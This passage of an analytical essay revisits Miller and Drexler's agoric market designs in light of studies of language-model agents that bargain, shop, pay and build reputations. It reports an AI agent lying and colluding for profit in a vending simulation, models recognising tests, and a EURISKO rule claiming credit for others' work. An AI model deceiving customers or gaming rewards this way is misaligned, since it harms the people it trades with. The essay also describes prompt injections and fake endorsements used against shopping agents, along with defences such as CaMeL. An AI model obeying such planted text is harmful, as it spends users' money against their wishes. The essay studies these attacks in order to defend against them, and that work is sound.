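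Speed may explain much of the advantage. The programs paused for only about a second between actions in five of the experiments, and for about five seconds in the other. The laboratory design may also have helped them, because everyone received their buying and selling orders at once. Foresight's 2011 review for the UK government, *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, reported new experiments in which orders arrived gradually and the programs were no longer clearly better than people. Speed can even be harmful. In later laboratory markets, fast ZIP traders captured very little of the gain when they faced a monopoly or only two competitors.

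People may also trade differently if they know about the programs. Foresight describes 18 sessions run by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt, some with simple trading programs. Markets with programs were more efficient than markets with only people when the people knew the programs were there, and less efficient when they didn't.

Language models also do well when the rules are strict and the value of the good is clear. In 2025 Thomas Henning and colleagues tested them in a well-known laboratory market for an asset that pays dividends. Traders can calculate what the asset is worth, yet people often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. When language models traded with each other, prices mostly stayed near that value, with only small bubbles. But the models did not have to persuade anyone or judge whether a seller was honest.

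### Bargaining in conversation

In the 1990s, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a one-day marketplace in which about 200 people delegated their bargaining over goods to software agents. Users of their system, Kasbah, set a target price, a limit price and how quickly the agent should move from one to the other. The agents followed fixed schedules, so the people supplied nearly all the judgement.

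*Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar market that Anthropic ran with language models in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the binding version, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods in person.

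Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. The difference was considerable:

- People with Opus made about two more deals each.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.
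- One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer.

The price estimates come from completed deals, so some of the difference may be due to Opus finding better trading partners. The traders were also colleagues, which made the market friendly. Still, the random assignment of models makes this unusually good evidence that bargaining ability matters. Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models negotiated better. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), research on bargaining between agents has found large gaps in performance, overspending and unreasonable deals.

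Instructions made much less difference than the choice of model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. The buyers among them didn't pay significantly less, and the sellers got about $6 more, mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. In other simulations, though, sellers told to open with an extreme price did get more, so the effect of instructions may depend on how specific they are.

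### Choosing among many offers

Finding and comparing offers can be harder than haggling over one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer's gain was all or nothing:

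gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. A suitable meal for $10 gives a gain of $22 − $10 = $12. The same meal at a restaurant without music gives a loss of $10, so an agent that just picks the lowest price can do badly.

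GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the market gave them the three best-matching businesses. The leading companies' models did worse when they had to search for themselves, though they still did better than an ideal shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about amenities, so the ability to ask questions was clearly useful.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

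One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. The first offer may well be a bad one when a long list leads an agent to contact unsuitable businesses, though taking it does no harm if all the businesses are identical. Businesses in such a market would also gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food.

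These models are now more than a year old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit published in October, still found that AI shoppers favoured options that appeared early.

### Resisting deception

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat. Some put fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about rivals in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, which is text written so that a model mistakes it for an instruction. One restaurant's injection was disguised as a system message telling customers' agents to always choose that restaurant.

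The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating business. Ordinary persuasion, such as fake credentials, also worked on these models.

Crude attacks may now threaten the best models less than believable claims do. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested whether persuasive wording could get Claude, GPT and Gemini models to recommend a product over an established brand. It then calculated how large a price cut would have had the same effect.

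| Wording | How often it succeeded | Equivalent price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (expert or official approval) | 73% | 15.3% |
| Social proof (popularity with other buyers) | 51% | 7.4% |
| Anchoring (comparison with a higher figure) | 13% | 1.5% |
| Scarcity (limited supply) | 12% | 1.3% |
| Loss aversion (fear of missing out) | 10% | 0.9% |

Claims of authority worked almost every time on Gemini. The result for Claude was much less certain, with a plausible range from 24% to 85%. It is reasonable for an agent to give such claims some weight, because a real endorsement is evidence of quality. But an agent that can't check an endorsement gives sellers a reason to invent one, which costs them far less than cutting the price by 15%.

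Dishonest sellers are an even greater problem when buyers can't judge quality after the purchase. In car repair, for example, a customer may never learn whether an expensive repair was necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put GPT-5.1 agents on both sides of such a market. When agents met only once, sellers often offered deals on which customers should expect to lose money, and the agents cooperated much less successfully than people had in similar experiments. When the same agents met repeatedly, sellers lowered their prices and customers returned. But customers looked mostly at the price, so sellers got away with widespread fraud.

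### Running a shop

A shopkeeper needs all of these abilities at once. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025, with help from Andon Labs. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that would have cost it about $15.

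In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, including payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods. It also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and pressure the shopkeeper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop made money. Since the model, the tools and the management all changed, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

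Some AI-run shops therefore no longer typically sell at a loss, but determined customers could still exploit the agents. *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a related vending-machine agent into giving away its entire stock. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September 2026 and had few customers and little that anyone wanted to buy. An agent that resists discounts can still lose money if it stocks things that customers don't want.

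Newer models can also be too ruthless. In July 2026 TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best result so far in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, partly by lying and colluding. Profit may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent trades, at least from its customers' point of view.

### Can market rules make up for weak agents?

Rules help most when they work even if agents don't understand them. Gode and Sunder's budget constraint is the clearest case. Their random traders didn't need to know how to avoid losses, because the market blocked any trade that would cause one. A payment system that blocks any purchase above a user's limit would protect a language-model agent in the same way.

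A similar rule might correct the preference for first offers. The market could collect offers for a minute and then release them together, like the clearinghouse in POPCORN. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, leading models showed almost no preference for position when shown a list of three identical businesses. Given the newer evidence in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, it would be safer to shuffle the list for each customer as well. The agents might still choose carelessly, but no business would gain by being first.

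Rules that rely on agents to work out one another's incentives are less dependable. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage 2 and a major one costs it 6. If the garage charges 5 and 9, it earns 3 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. If it charges 5 and 12, it earns twice as much from the major one. If customers can check which repair they received, a careful customer should prefer the first set of prices, and an honest garage could win business by offering them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, some markets let customers check which service they received, but neither sellers nor customers took advantage of it.

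A market could also prevent much of the persuasion by banning free text and letting sellers submit only a price and a standard list of features. This would make it more like the auctions in which simple programs do well. However, customers' agents could no longer ask about anything missing from the list, which was the main benefit of conversation in Bansal and colleagues' market. Sellers could still lie about the listed features, and preventing that takes an outside check, such as a reputation system or an inspector, however clever the agents are.

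### When some people have better agents

In *Project Deal*, most of the price advantage came from having a better agent than the other side. Anthropic estimates that upgrading the seller's agent raises the price by about as much as upgrading the buyer's agent lowers it, so the price barely changes if both sides upgrade. Each person still has a reason to pay for a better agent. Upgrading both agents also has some benefit, because stronger agents completed more deals, and a deal that both sides want creates value.

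Participants made about five deals each on average. At a loss of roughly $2.50 a deal, a person with the weaker agent would lose about $13 of a $100 budget, not counting any deals the agent failed to make.

People didn't seem to notice this. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Haiku 4.06 on average and deals made by Opus 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is a problem for Miller and Drexler's expectation that competition would weed out poor business agents. Competition can do that only if poor results lead someone to replace the agent, and a user who thinks a bad deal was fair has no reason to switch.

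Anthropic could measure the difference between agents because different agents sold the same goods in parallel markets. An ordinary user can't arrange that, but an independent testing organisation could do something similar and publish what each agent typically pays or earns.

Strict market rules can also narrow the gap between weak and strong traders. In a second-price auction, a simple agent that bids what the item is worth to its user does as well as a more capable one, if both know that value. With a posted price, there is nothing to negotiate. Not every auction has this effect, since the IBM programs beat people in a double auction with strict rules. The seller also usually chooses how to sell, and a seller with a strong agent may prefer to haggle.

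## What became of the agoric designs for property, payment and trust?

Strict market rules protect a weak trader only if something enforces them. Human law mostly punishes people after they break a rule, whereas a computer system can make some violations impossible. To use this advantage, Miller and Drexler outlined foundations for property and payment in *Markets and Computation* that no program could get around. They relied on reputation to encourage honesty and quality, which software can't enforce.

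### Three ways to gain access

Property rested on capability security, a design in which a program can use only what it has an unforgeable reference to. Program A can get a reference to B in three ways:

- A's creator has access to B and passes it on when it creates A.
- A program that has access to B sends it to A in a message.
- A creates B.

Under capability security, A can't gain access to B by guessing B's name or finding it in a directory. On an ordinary personal computer, a game often runs with all its user's permissions and could read the user's tax records. With capability security, the game can't read the records because it never receives a reference to them, so nobody has to forbid it.

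Suppose Ana has $500 in a digital wallet and wants an agent to buy running shoes. If she gives the agent her password, it can spend everything, and so can anyone who tricks it into revealing the password. Instead, her wallet program creates a purse that holds $80, can pay only three named shops and expires on Friday. When Ana starts the agent, she gives it a reference to the purse but not to the wallet. The agent finds a pair for $70, moves $70 into a new purse and sends that purse to the shop.

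If the shop then demands a $400 customs charge, the agent can't pay it, however convincing the demand, because neither the agent nor the shop has access to the wallet. The purse limits Ana's loss to $80, but the agent could still spend that money on bad shoes.

Miller and Drexler argued that such limits belong in the lowest layer of a system. Security "rests on inabilities", they wrote, and software added on top can't remove abilities from the layer underneath. The same reasoning applies to prompts, since a language model that has Ana's password can still overspend after she tells it not to.

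### From E to smart contracts

Miller and several colleagues put these ideas into E, a programming language from 1997. *Capability-Based Financial Instruments*, one of the later papers on Agoric's list, shows how to build money in E. To pay Bob $10, Alice moves $10 from her main purse into a new one and sends him the new one, so he never gets access to her main purse. Bob then moves the money into a purse of his own, which accepts deposits only from purses of the same currency, so Alice can't pay with counterfeit money.

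E found few users, but some of its ideas reached JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. MetaMask, for example, isolates its plug-ins with a hardened form of JavaScript that Miller helped to design. In 2018 an attacker took over event-stream, a popular free JavaScript component, and used it to steal from users of a Bitcoin wallet. Kate Sills of Agoric argued that the attack would have failed if the component had received only the access it needed.

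Contracts written as programs, which the computer scientist Nick Szabo named "smart contracts" in the 1990s, became common after Ethereum launched in 2015. Instead of purses, most Ethereum tokens each use a central table of who owns how much, and an owner can authorise another program to spend up to some allowance. The allowance could be as narrow as Ana's $80, and Miller considered such narrow permissions essential, but many applications request an unlimited one so that users won't have to approve again. Thieves have stolen tokens by tricking people into approving such unlimited requests.

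### When a message can redirect a program

In the 1988 design, a message can request something from an object, but the object's own code determines the response. Miller and Drexler noted that even a program designed to be sceptical depends on this protection, because an attacker could otherwise bypass its defences by "the equivalent of brain surgery".

A language-model agent lacks this separation between code and messages. The user's request, the developer's rules, a web page and a seller's reply all reach the model as text, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it. No label reliably stops the model from treating a sentence in a product description as an instruction. Prompt injection, which worked on several models in Bansal and colleagues' market, exploits this. The attacker can get the agent to follow their instructions without altering the model or breaking into its computer,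 so encapsulation in the 1988 sense stays intact.

Capability researchers already knew of a related problem. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a file of billing records. When a user named that file as the output file, the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy". Capabilities prevent this, because the user would have to supply a reference to the output file and has none to the billing file. They don't fully solve Ana's problem, because her agent legitimately holds her purse while it reads what the shops have written.

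CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to restore the separation. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter (ordinary software, with no language model in it) runs the plan and operates the tools.
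3. When the plan needs a fact from an email or web page, a second model extracts it. This model can't use tools or give the planner instructions.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the action.

Suppose Ana asks for a shop's receipt to be emailed to her accountant. Hidden text in the receipt can't add a second email, because the plan contains only one. If the text replaced the accountant's address, the label would show that the new address came from the receipt, and a suitable policy would block the email.

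In the team's own tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, a modest drop from 84% for an undefended system. But someone has to write the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are written in a version of Python, which is so flexible that it's hard to prove in advance where information will flow. CaMeL also doesn't stop lies. If a page falsely claims that experts prefer a certain shoe, the second model may report the claim accurately, and CaMeL may buy the shoe because of it.

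### Paying for each use

Miller and Drexler expected secure property to change how people sell software. Charging for copies discourages occasional users, and the problem is worse for programs built from other programs. If a program uses five components that sell for $200 each, a buyer has to pay at least $1,000, even to run it only 100 times. If each component earned one cent per use, those 100 runs would cost $5. Heavy users would give up some uses of little value, because every use would have a price. Miller and Drexler thought the gain from new occasional users would probably outweigh this loss.

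Copying was the obstacle, and they saw two ways around it. Software authors could keep their programs on guarded machines and let customers use them over a network, or customers could run encrypted programs in tamper-proof boxes that kept the code hidden.

The network option prevailed, and cloud and AI companies now keep their programs on their own machines and charge by use. Customers never receive the code, and this security lets the companies charge this way, as Miller and Drexler predicted. Much other online software is sold by monthly subscription, though, which again costs light users as much as heavy ones. In 1999 Szabo suggested that people resist tiny payments because deciding whether each one is worthwhile takes more effort than the payment is worth. This may be less of a problem for agents, though their decisions also take computing time.

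The forecast for software components was mostly wrong. Programmers now reuse one another's work far more than they did in 1988, but they mainly reuse open-source code, which is free to copy and use. In 2024 the software company Synopsys reported finding open-source code in 96% of the commercial programs it had audited. Most people who write open-source code earn nothing when it runs. Miller and Drexler had noticed that academics shared useful software for the sake of reputation, but they expected commercial reuse to need royalties.

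### Tamper-proof boxes and trusted banks

Miller and Drexler's "opaque box" contained a processor, a battery, a memory with a secret key, and sensors that would erase the memory if anyone tried to open the box. Encrypted programs could be stored outside the box but run only inside it, where a bank branch would collect royalties.

IBM began selling a very similar device in the late 1990s, but banks mostly used it to guard their own keys and customers' PINs. Many cloud companies now offer "confidential computing", in which part of a processor hides its work from the machine's owner. It is usually used to protect a customer's data from the cloud company, whereas the opaque box was meant to protect an author's program from the customer. Confidential computing is still vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2025 US researchers used an attack they called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from recent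 Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

Money was harder to design than storage or processor time. Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way for two machines that distrusted each other to exchange money without a bank that both trusted. They expected many local currencies, with exchange rates between them. Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999), in *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, added that a program traveling between computers carries its money as data, which the host computer may be able to read. They suggested keeping small balances with each host, so that a host would gain less by stealing once than by staying in business. Today's agents mostly avoid this problem because they generally stay on their operators' servers and send signed payments.

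Bitcoin showed in 2009 that a network can transfer money without a trusted bank, but agents mostly use money that depends on a company. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined x402, a payment system for software. Of the $52.7 million that had passed through x402's known operators, 99.6% was in USDC, a token that moves on a ledger without a bank but that the company Circle issues and redeems for dollars. One currency dominates these payments, instead of many local ones.

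### How an agent makes a purchase

The name x402 comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone largely unused since the 1990s. Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast:

1. The agent requests the forecast from a server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, such as one cent.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network fee. The server supplies the forecast.

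This is charge-per-use almost as Miller and Drexler imagined it. Nobody has to approve each payment, so the main safeguard is a limit on how much money the agent controls. Amazon's cloud service has added budget and time limits for agents that pay through it, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for shopping through an AI assistant. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* that the merchant keeps the official record of the order, while the agent pays with a token. The token is valid for one merchant and one checkout, with a spending limit and an expiry time, which makes it very similar to Ana's purse.

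Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving what the user authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, which Google published in April 2026. If the user is present, their agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the order. The user then sees the details on a screen that no language model controls, and approves two signed statements, or mandates, one for the merchant and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both mandates contain the same short code calculated from the order, so if anyone changes the price or swaps an item, the codes no longer match.

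If Ana wants to leave, she approves "open" mandates that state her limits and name her agent's signing key. The agent later signs a specific order with that key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within her limits before they accept it.

A valid signature doesn't show that the agent chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested prompt injection against the first version of AP2, points out that the protocol controls what an agent executes but not how it decides. Aviv and colleagues found 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of set-up. For instance, a seller can corrupt product data so that the agent prepares a valid mandate for the wrong item. The team demonstrated the attacks on a system they had built, because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

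Problems can also arise between steps that are each correct. Jiang and colleagues modelled these three protocols and a fourth, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, in software that searches the possible sequences of messages for violations, such as one authorisation causing two payments. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies and confirmed ten representative ones with working code or other concrete tests.

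Shops and agents also have to agree on which protocol to use. Bredin and colleagues wrote in 1999 that agents would need either a single standard or a common language for describing each market's rules. The number of standards is still growing. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify joined Sierra's new protocol project although they already belonged to a rival one run by Visa.

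### How much do agents really buy?

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count of x402 payments by the analytics company Chainalysis. It covers Base, the blockchain that carries most of these payments. The total rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents, so a card fee could exceed the price.

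However, the number of payments is a poor measure of trade because anyone can pay themselves. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base between September 2025 and June 2026.

| What the records show | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money only circulated within a closed group | 21.2% |
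| Payer and recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets | 63.8% |
| Neither of these | 15.0% |

Payments within a linked group aren't necessarily fake, because one company may hold wallets for many customers, but they aren't evidence of independent buyers. Inflating the payment count is cheap, since the facilitators' network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Ling and colleagues could trace $187,861 to services listed in the main x402 catalogue. The total for genuine trade could be anywhere between that amount and $20.3 million.

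Even genuine purchases may come from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million in payments across three blockchains since May 2025. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months, appeared to come from AI agents. The tests relied on variation in the size of a payer's payments, so they would miss an agent that kept buying the same service at the same price. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of about $15.0 million for x402 but doesn't separate agents from scripts.

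Grigera Naón reports, as one sign of more serious use, that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But a script can also spend money as soon as it arrives, so the drop may not reflect more serious use.

Few sellers of small services have earned much so far. The x402 catalogue listed more than 25,000 offers on Base, but payments for them went to only 811 recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median income was $3.96. The technology for charging per use now works, but most of these sellers have few or no customers.

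### Why blacklists fail

A market can warn buyers about bad sellers or help them find good ones. Miller and Drexler expected warnings to fail wherever new identities are cheap. Suppose a seller gains $50 from each fraud and can open a new account for five cents. Blacklisting the old account then costs the seller only five cents per fraud. A good record is a better deterrent, because a seller who changes identity loses it. The system only has to prevent sellers from posing as one another, which digital signatures can do.

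Honest newcomers suffer, though, because they have no record either. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that this harm is hard to avoid. If people can change identities freely, a community that treats newcomers no worse than established members gives cheats a reason to keep starting again under new names.

Miller and Drexler's solution was for newcomers to post a bond, money that a third party holds and pays out if the seller breaks an agreement. If a fraud gains g and the third party detects it with probability q, a bond of size B deters a seller who cares only about money when

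q × B > g

A bond has to exceed $100 to deter a $50 fraud that the third party detects half the time, and $1,000 if it detects only one fraud in 20. Bonds therefore work better for promises that are easy to check, such as a delivery date, than for promises about the quality of car repairs or financial advice.

A reputation service would make anonymous purchases to find out which sellers were good, then sell the results. If a seller cheats one customer in ten, twenty test purchases will catch at least one fraud with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Unless the seller can recognise testers, it has to treat every customer well to protect itself, so ordinary customers benefit too.

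### Ratings for AI agents

ERC-8004, a proposed standard that has run on Ethereum since January 2026, gives agents a public identity and a place to collect feedback. Anyone can write software that calculates scores from the feedback. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains in August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, so a large number of registered agents doesn't imply much trade.

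The feedback is weak evidence. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which more than 98% of records on the three blockchains with the most identities include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median network fee for submitting such a record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain, so an agent's owner could buy 1,000 excellent ratings for about $55 or $4, respectively. According to ASPERN's dashboard *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, ten addresses wrote 38% of all ratings, and 89% of rated agents had only one rater.

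*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that the ERC-8004 registry can't yet serve as a signal of trust. The registry's designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but those services don't exist yet. This is close to what Miller and Drexler would have predicted. They required identities that nobody can forge, which ERC-8004 provides, but a good record also has to be expensive to fake.

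Online shops deal with the same problem by marking reviews from verified buyers. A fake reviewer then has to buy the product to get the mark, although dishonest sellers sometimes refund the purchase. Since October 2024, US regulators have also been able to fine businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews. Proof of payment would help less on x402, where Ling and colleagues found that sellers could pay themselves for a fraction of a cent.

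*AgentValve* instead limits the total trust that honest agents extend to a group of identities. If honest agents are willing to risk a total of $30 on a cheat and everyone the cheat vouches for, the cheat can't raise that limit by creating 10,000 false identities that praise one another. The limit works somewhat like a bond, except that the honest agents decide how much they can afford to lose. It may exclude honest newcomers whom nobody knows.

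### Sellers that recognise a test

Anonymous testing fails if a seller can tell testers from customers. In 2015, for example, US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

Language models can often recognise tests too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A selling agent that behaves honestly in a laboratory might therefore behave differently with customers, although the experiment did not measure whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

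ERC-8004 also lets agents request independent checks of their work, but an agent that requests a check knows it is coming, which removes the surprise that Miller and Drexler relied on. Miller and Drexler's test is stronger because the tester makes a real purchase through the same channel as everyone else. It should also suit small software services, since 20 test purchases at less than ten cents each would cost under $2. Testing a building contractor this way would be far more expensive.

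### Who is responsible when an agent errs?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. A buyer whose program places an order therefore can't usually cancel it just because she never saw it.

A business is generally responsible for what its own agent tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that companies can expect little help from this argument.

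It is less clear who should bear the loss when a seller deceives a customer's agent. Suppose a prompt injection leads Ana's agent to spend $80 on worthless shoes. The seller committed fraud but may have disappeared, and the agent's developer has probably limited its liability in the terms of use. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they don't compensate for purely financial losses like this one.

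The method of payment can matter more than the law. Ana could dispute a card payment, but an x402 payment is normally final unless the seller chooses to refund it. AP2's signed mandates would show what she had approved, which would help her if the order exceeded her limits but could count against her if a manipulated agent had stayed within them.

An injured party also has to find out whose agent it dealt with. Hodge notes that registration is voluntary and that most owners haven't registered their agents. Some companies therefore keep agents out altogether. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that can already pay. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acted for users with their permission.

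### New proposals for market rules

Miller and Drexler wanted computational markets to merge with the human economy, under a minimal set of rules built into software. Nenad Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more cautious in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They classify agent markets by whether people designed them and by how freely money and goods can pass between them and the human economy. If the present course continues, they expect a large market that nobody designed and that is closely connected to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to people. A barrier between the two would contain the damage, but it would also make the agents less useful.

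Tomasev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of virtual money to bid for scarce resources, so that rich users can't simply outbid poor ones. Equal budgets wouldn't make the agents equally capable. In *Project Deal*, everyone's agent had $100, but people whose agents used the stronger model still got better prices. Tomasev and colleagues also propose verifiable credentials for agents, records that let investigators trace harm to its source, and automated monitoring that passes difficult cases to people.

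Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), focus on the legal institutions that markets need. A business partner can identify and sue a registered company, but an agent may have no fixed identity and no assets to lose. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering agents and whether some should have a legal status like a company's. That status would need safeguards, because an owner could otherwise put risky business in the name of an agent with no money and avoid liability for its debts. Requiring each agent to hold assets or insurance would reduce this risk and would work much like the bonds that Miller and Drexler proposed for newcomers.

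## Did intelligence and coordination come from markets of agents?

Miller and Drexler wanted secure property and payment partly because they expected markets of programs to help create artificial intelligence. Many researchers in the 1980s thought an intelligent program would need a lot of expert knowledge, and that the main bottleneck was moving this knowledge from people into programs. *Markets and Computation* proposes paying people to transfer it. An engineer who knew about bridges could write a program that gave advice on them, and earn a fee whenever another program consulted it. The engineer would sell the advice but not the knowledge behind it, so competitors couldn't copy that knowledge immediately. They would eventually catch up, and the price of the advice would fall towards the cost of the computing time.

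Miller and Drexler also thought that the market itself would become intelligent. They separated intelligence from consciousness and will, and measured it by the range of goals a system can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it can achieve them. *Comparative Ecology* imagines a box with a window through which someone passes problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but can do little else. A box with a person in it solves more problems, and one with an industrial civilisation solves far more, although the civilisation as a whole has no goals of its own.

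The comparison doesn't show how much of a civilisation's ability comes from trade, because its members are already intelligent. A better test is to build a market out of simple programs and see what it can do.

### Firms inside the market

Miller and Drexler's argument from Coase, that small trades cost more to arrange than they save, implies a simple test. Suppose a task costs C to carry out, a better choice of who does it would save a fraction s of that cost, and arranging a trade costs k. Trade is worthwhile only if

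s × C > k

If s is 10% and k is 2 cents, tasks that cost less than 20 cents should be assigned to a program by instruction. Miller and Drexler expected some objects to be too small for accounts, some to be large enough to bargain, and those in between to keep accounts to guide planning but not negotiate. Competition would set the boundaries, because a computational "firm" of the wrong size would have higher costs than its rivals.

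They also expected markets to become more necessary once programs began to write programs. Automated programmers would at first have a "sharply limited ability to plan and comprehend", so large systems would have to consist of parts that worked without anyone understanding the whole.

### The bucket brigade

Suppose a program earns a reward only after taking a hundred steps. To learn from the reward, it has to work out which steps helped. In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland proposed using payments to solve this problem, in a method called the bucket brigade.

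Holland's programs consisted of many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a "strength" that served as its money. Rules whose conditions matched the current situation bid based on their strength. The highest bidders acted, and their bids went to the rules that had acted just before and set up the opportunity. Any outside reward went to the rules active when it arrived. Over many attempts, strength should flow back from the rules that finished a task to the earlier rules that made this possible.

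In practice these systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blamed unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, pointed out that Holland's rules also did not conserve money, so strength could appear from nothing and cause inflation.

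### Parasites in EURISKO

EURISKO's rules competed for a numerical "worth" instead of money, and this worth decided how much computing time they got. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, noticed that one of the first rules the program invented, H59, had quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

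Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules could modify EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it. He also reviewed the results about every 12 hours of running time, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones. When EURISKO's designs won a tournament of simulated space battles, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%.

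Miller and Drexler thought that freezing every rule that assigned worth was a poor solution, because a large part of the system could then never improve. But if those rules could change, groups of them might learn to reward one another. Miller and Drexler instead proposed a currency that no rule could create. Rules would pay each other for services and computing time, so a group that only passed money around would run out of it.

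### A chain of payments

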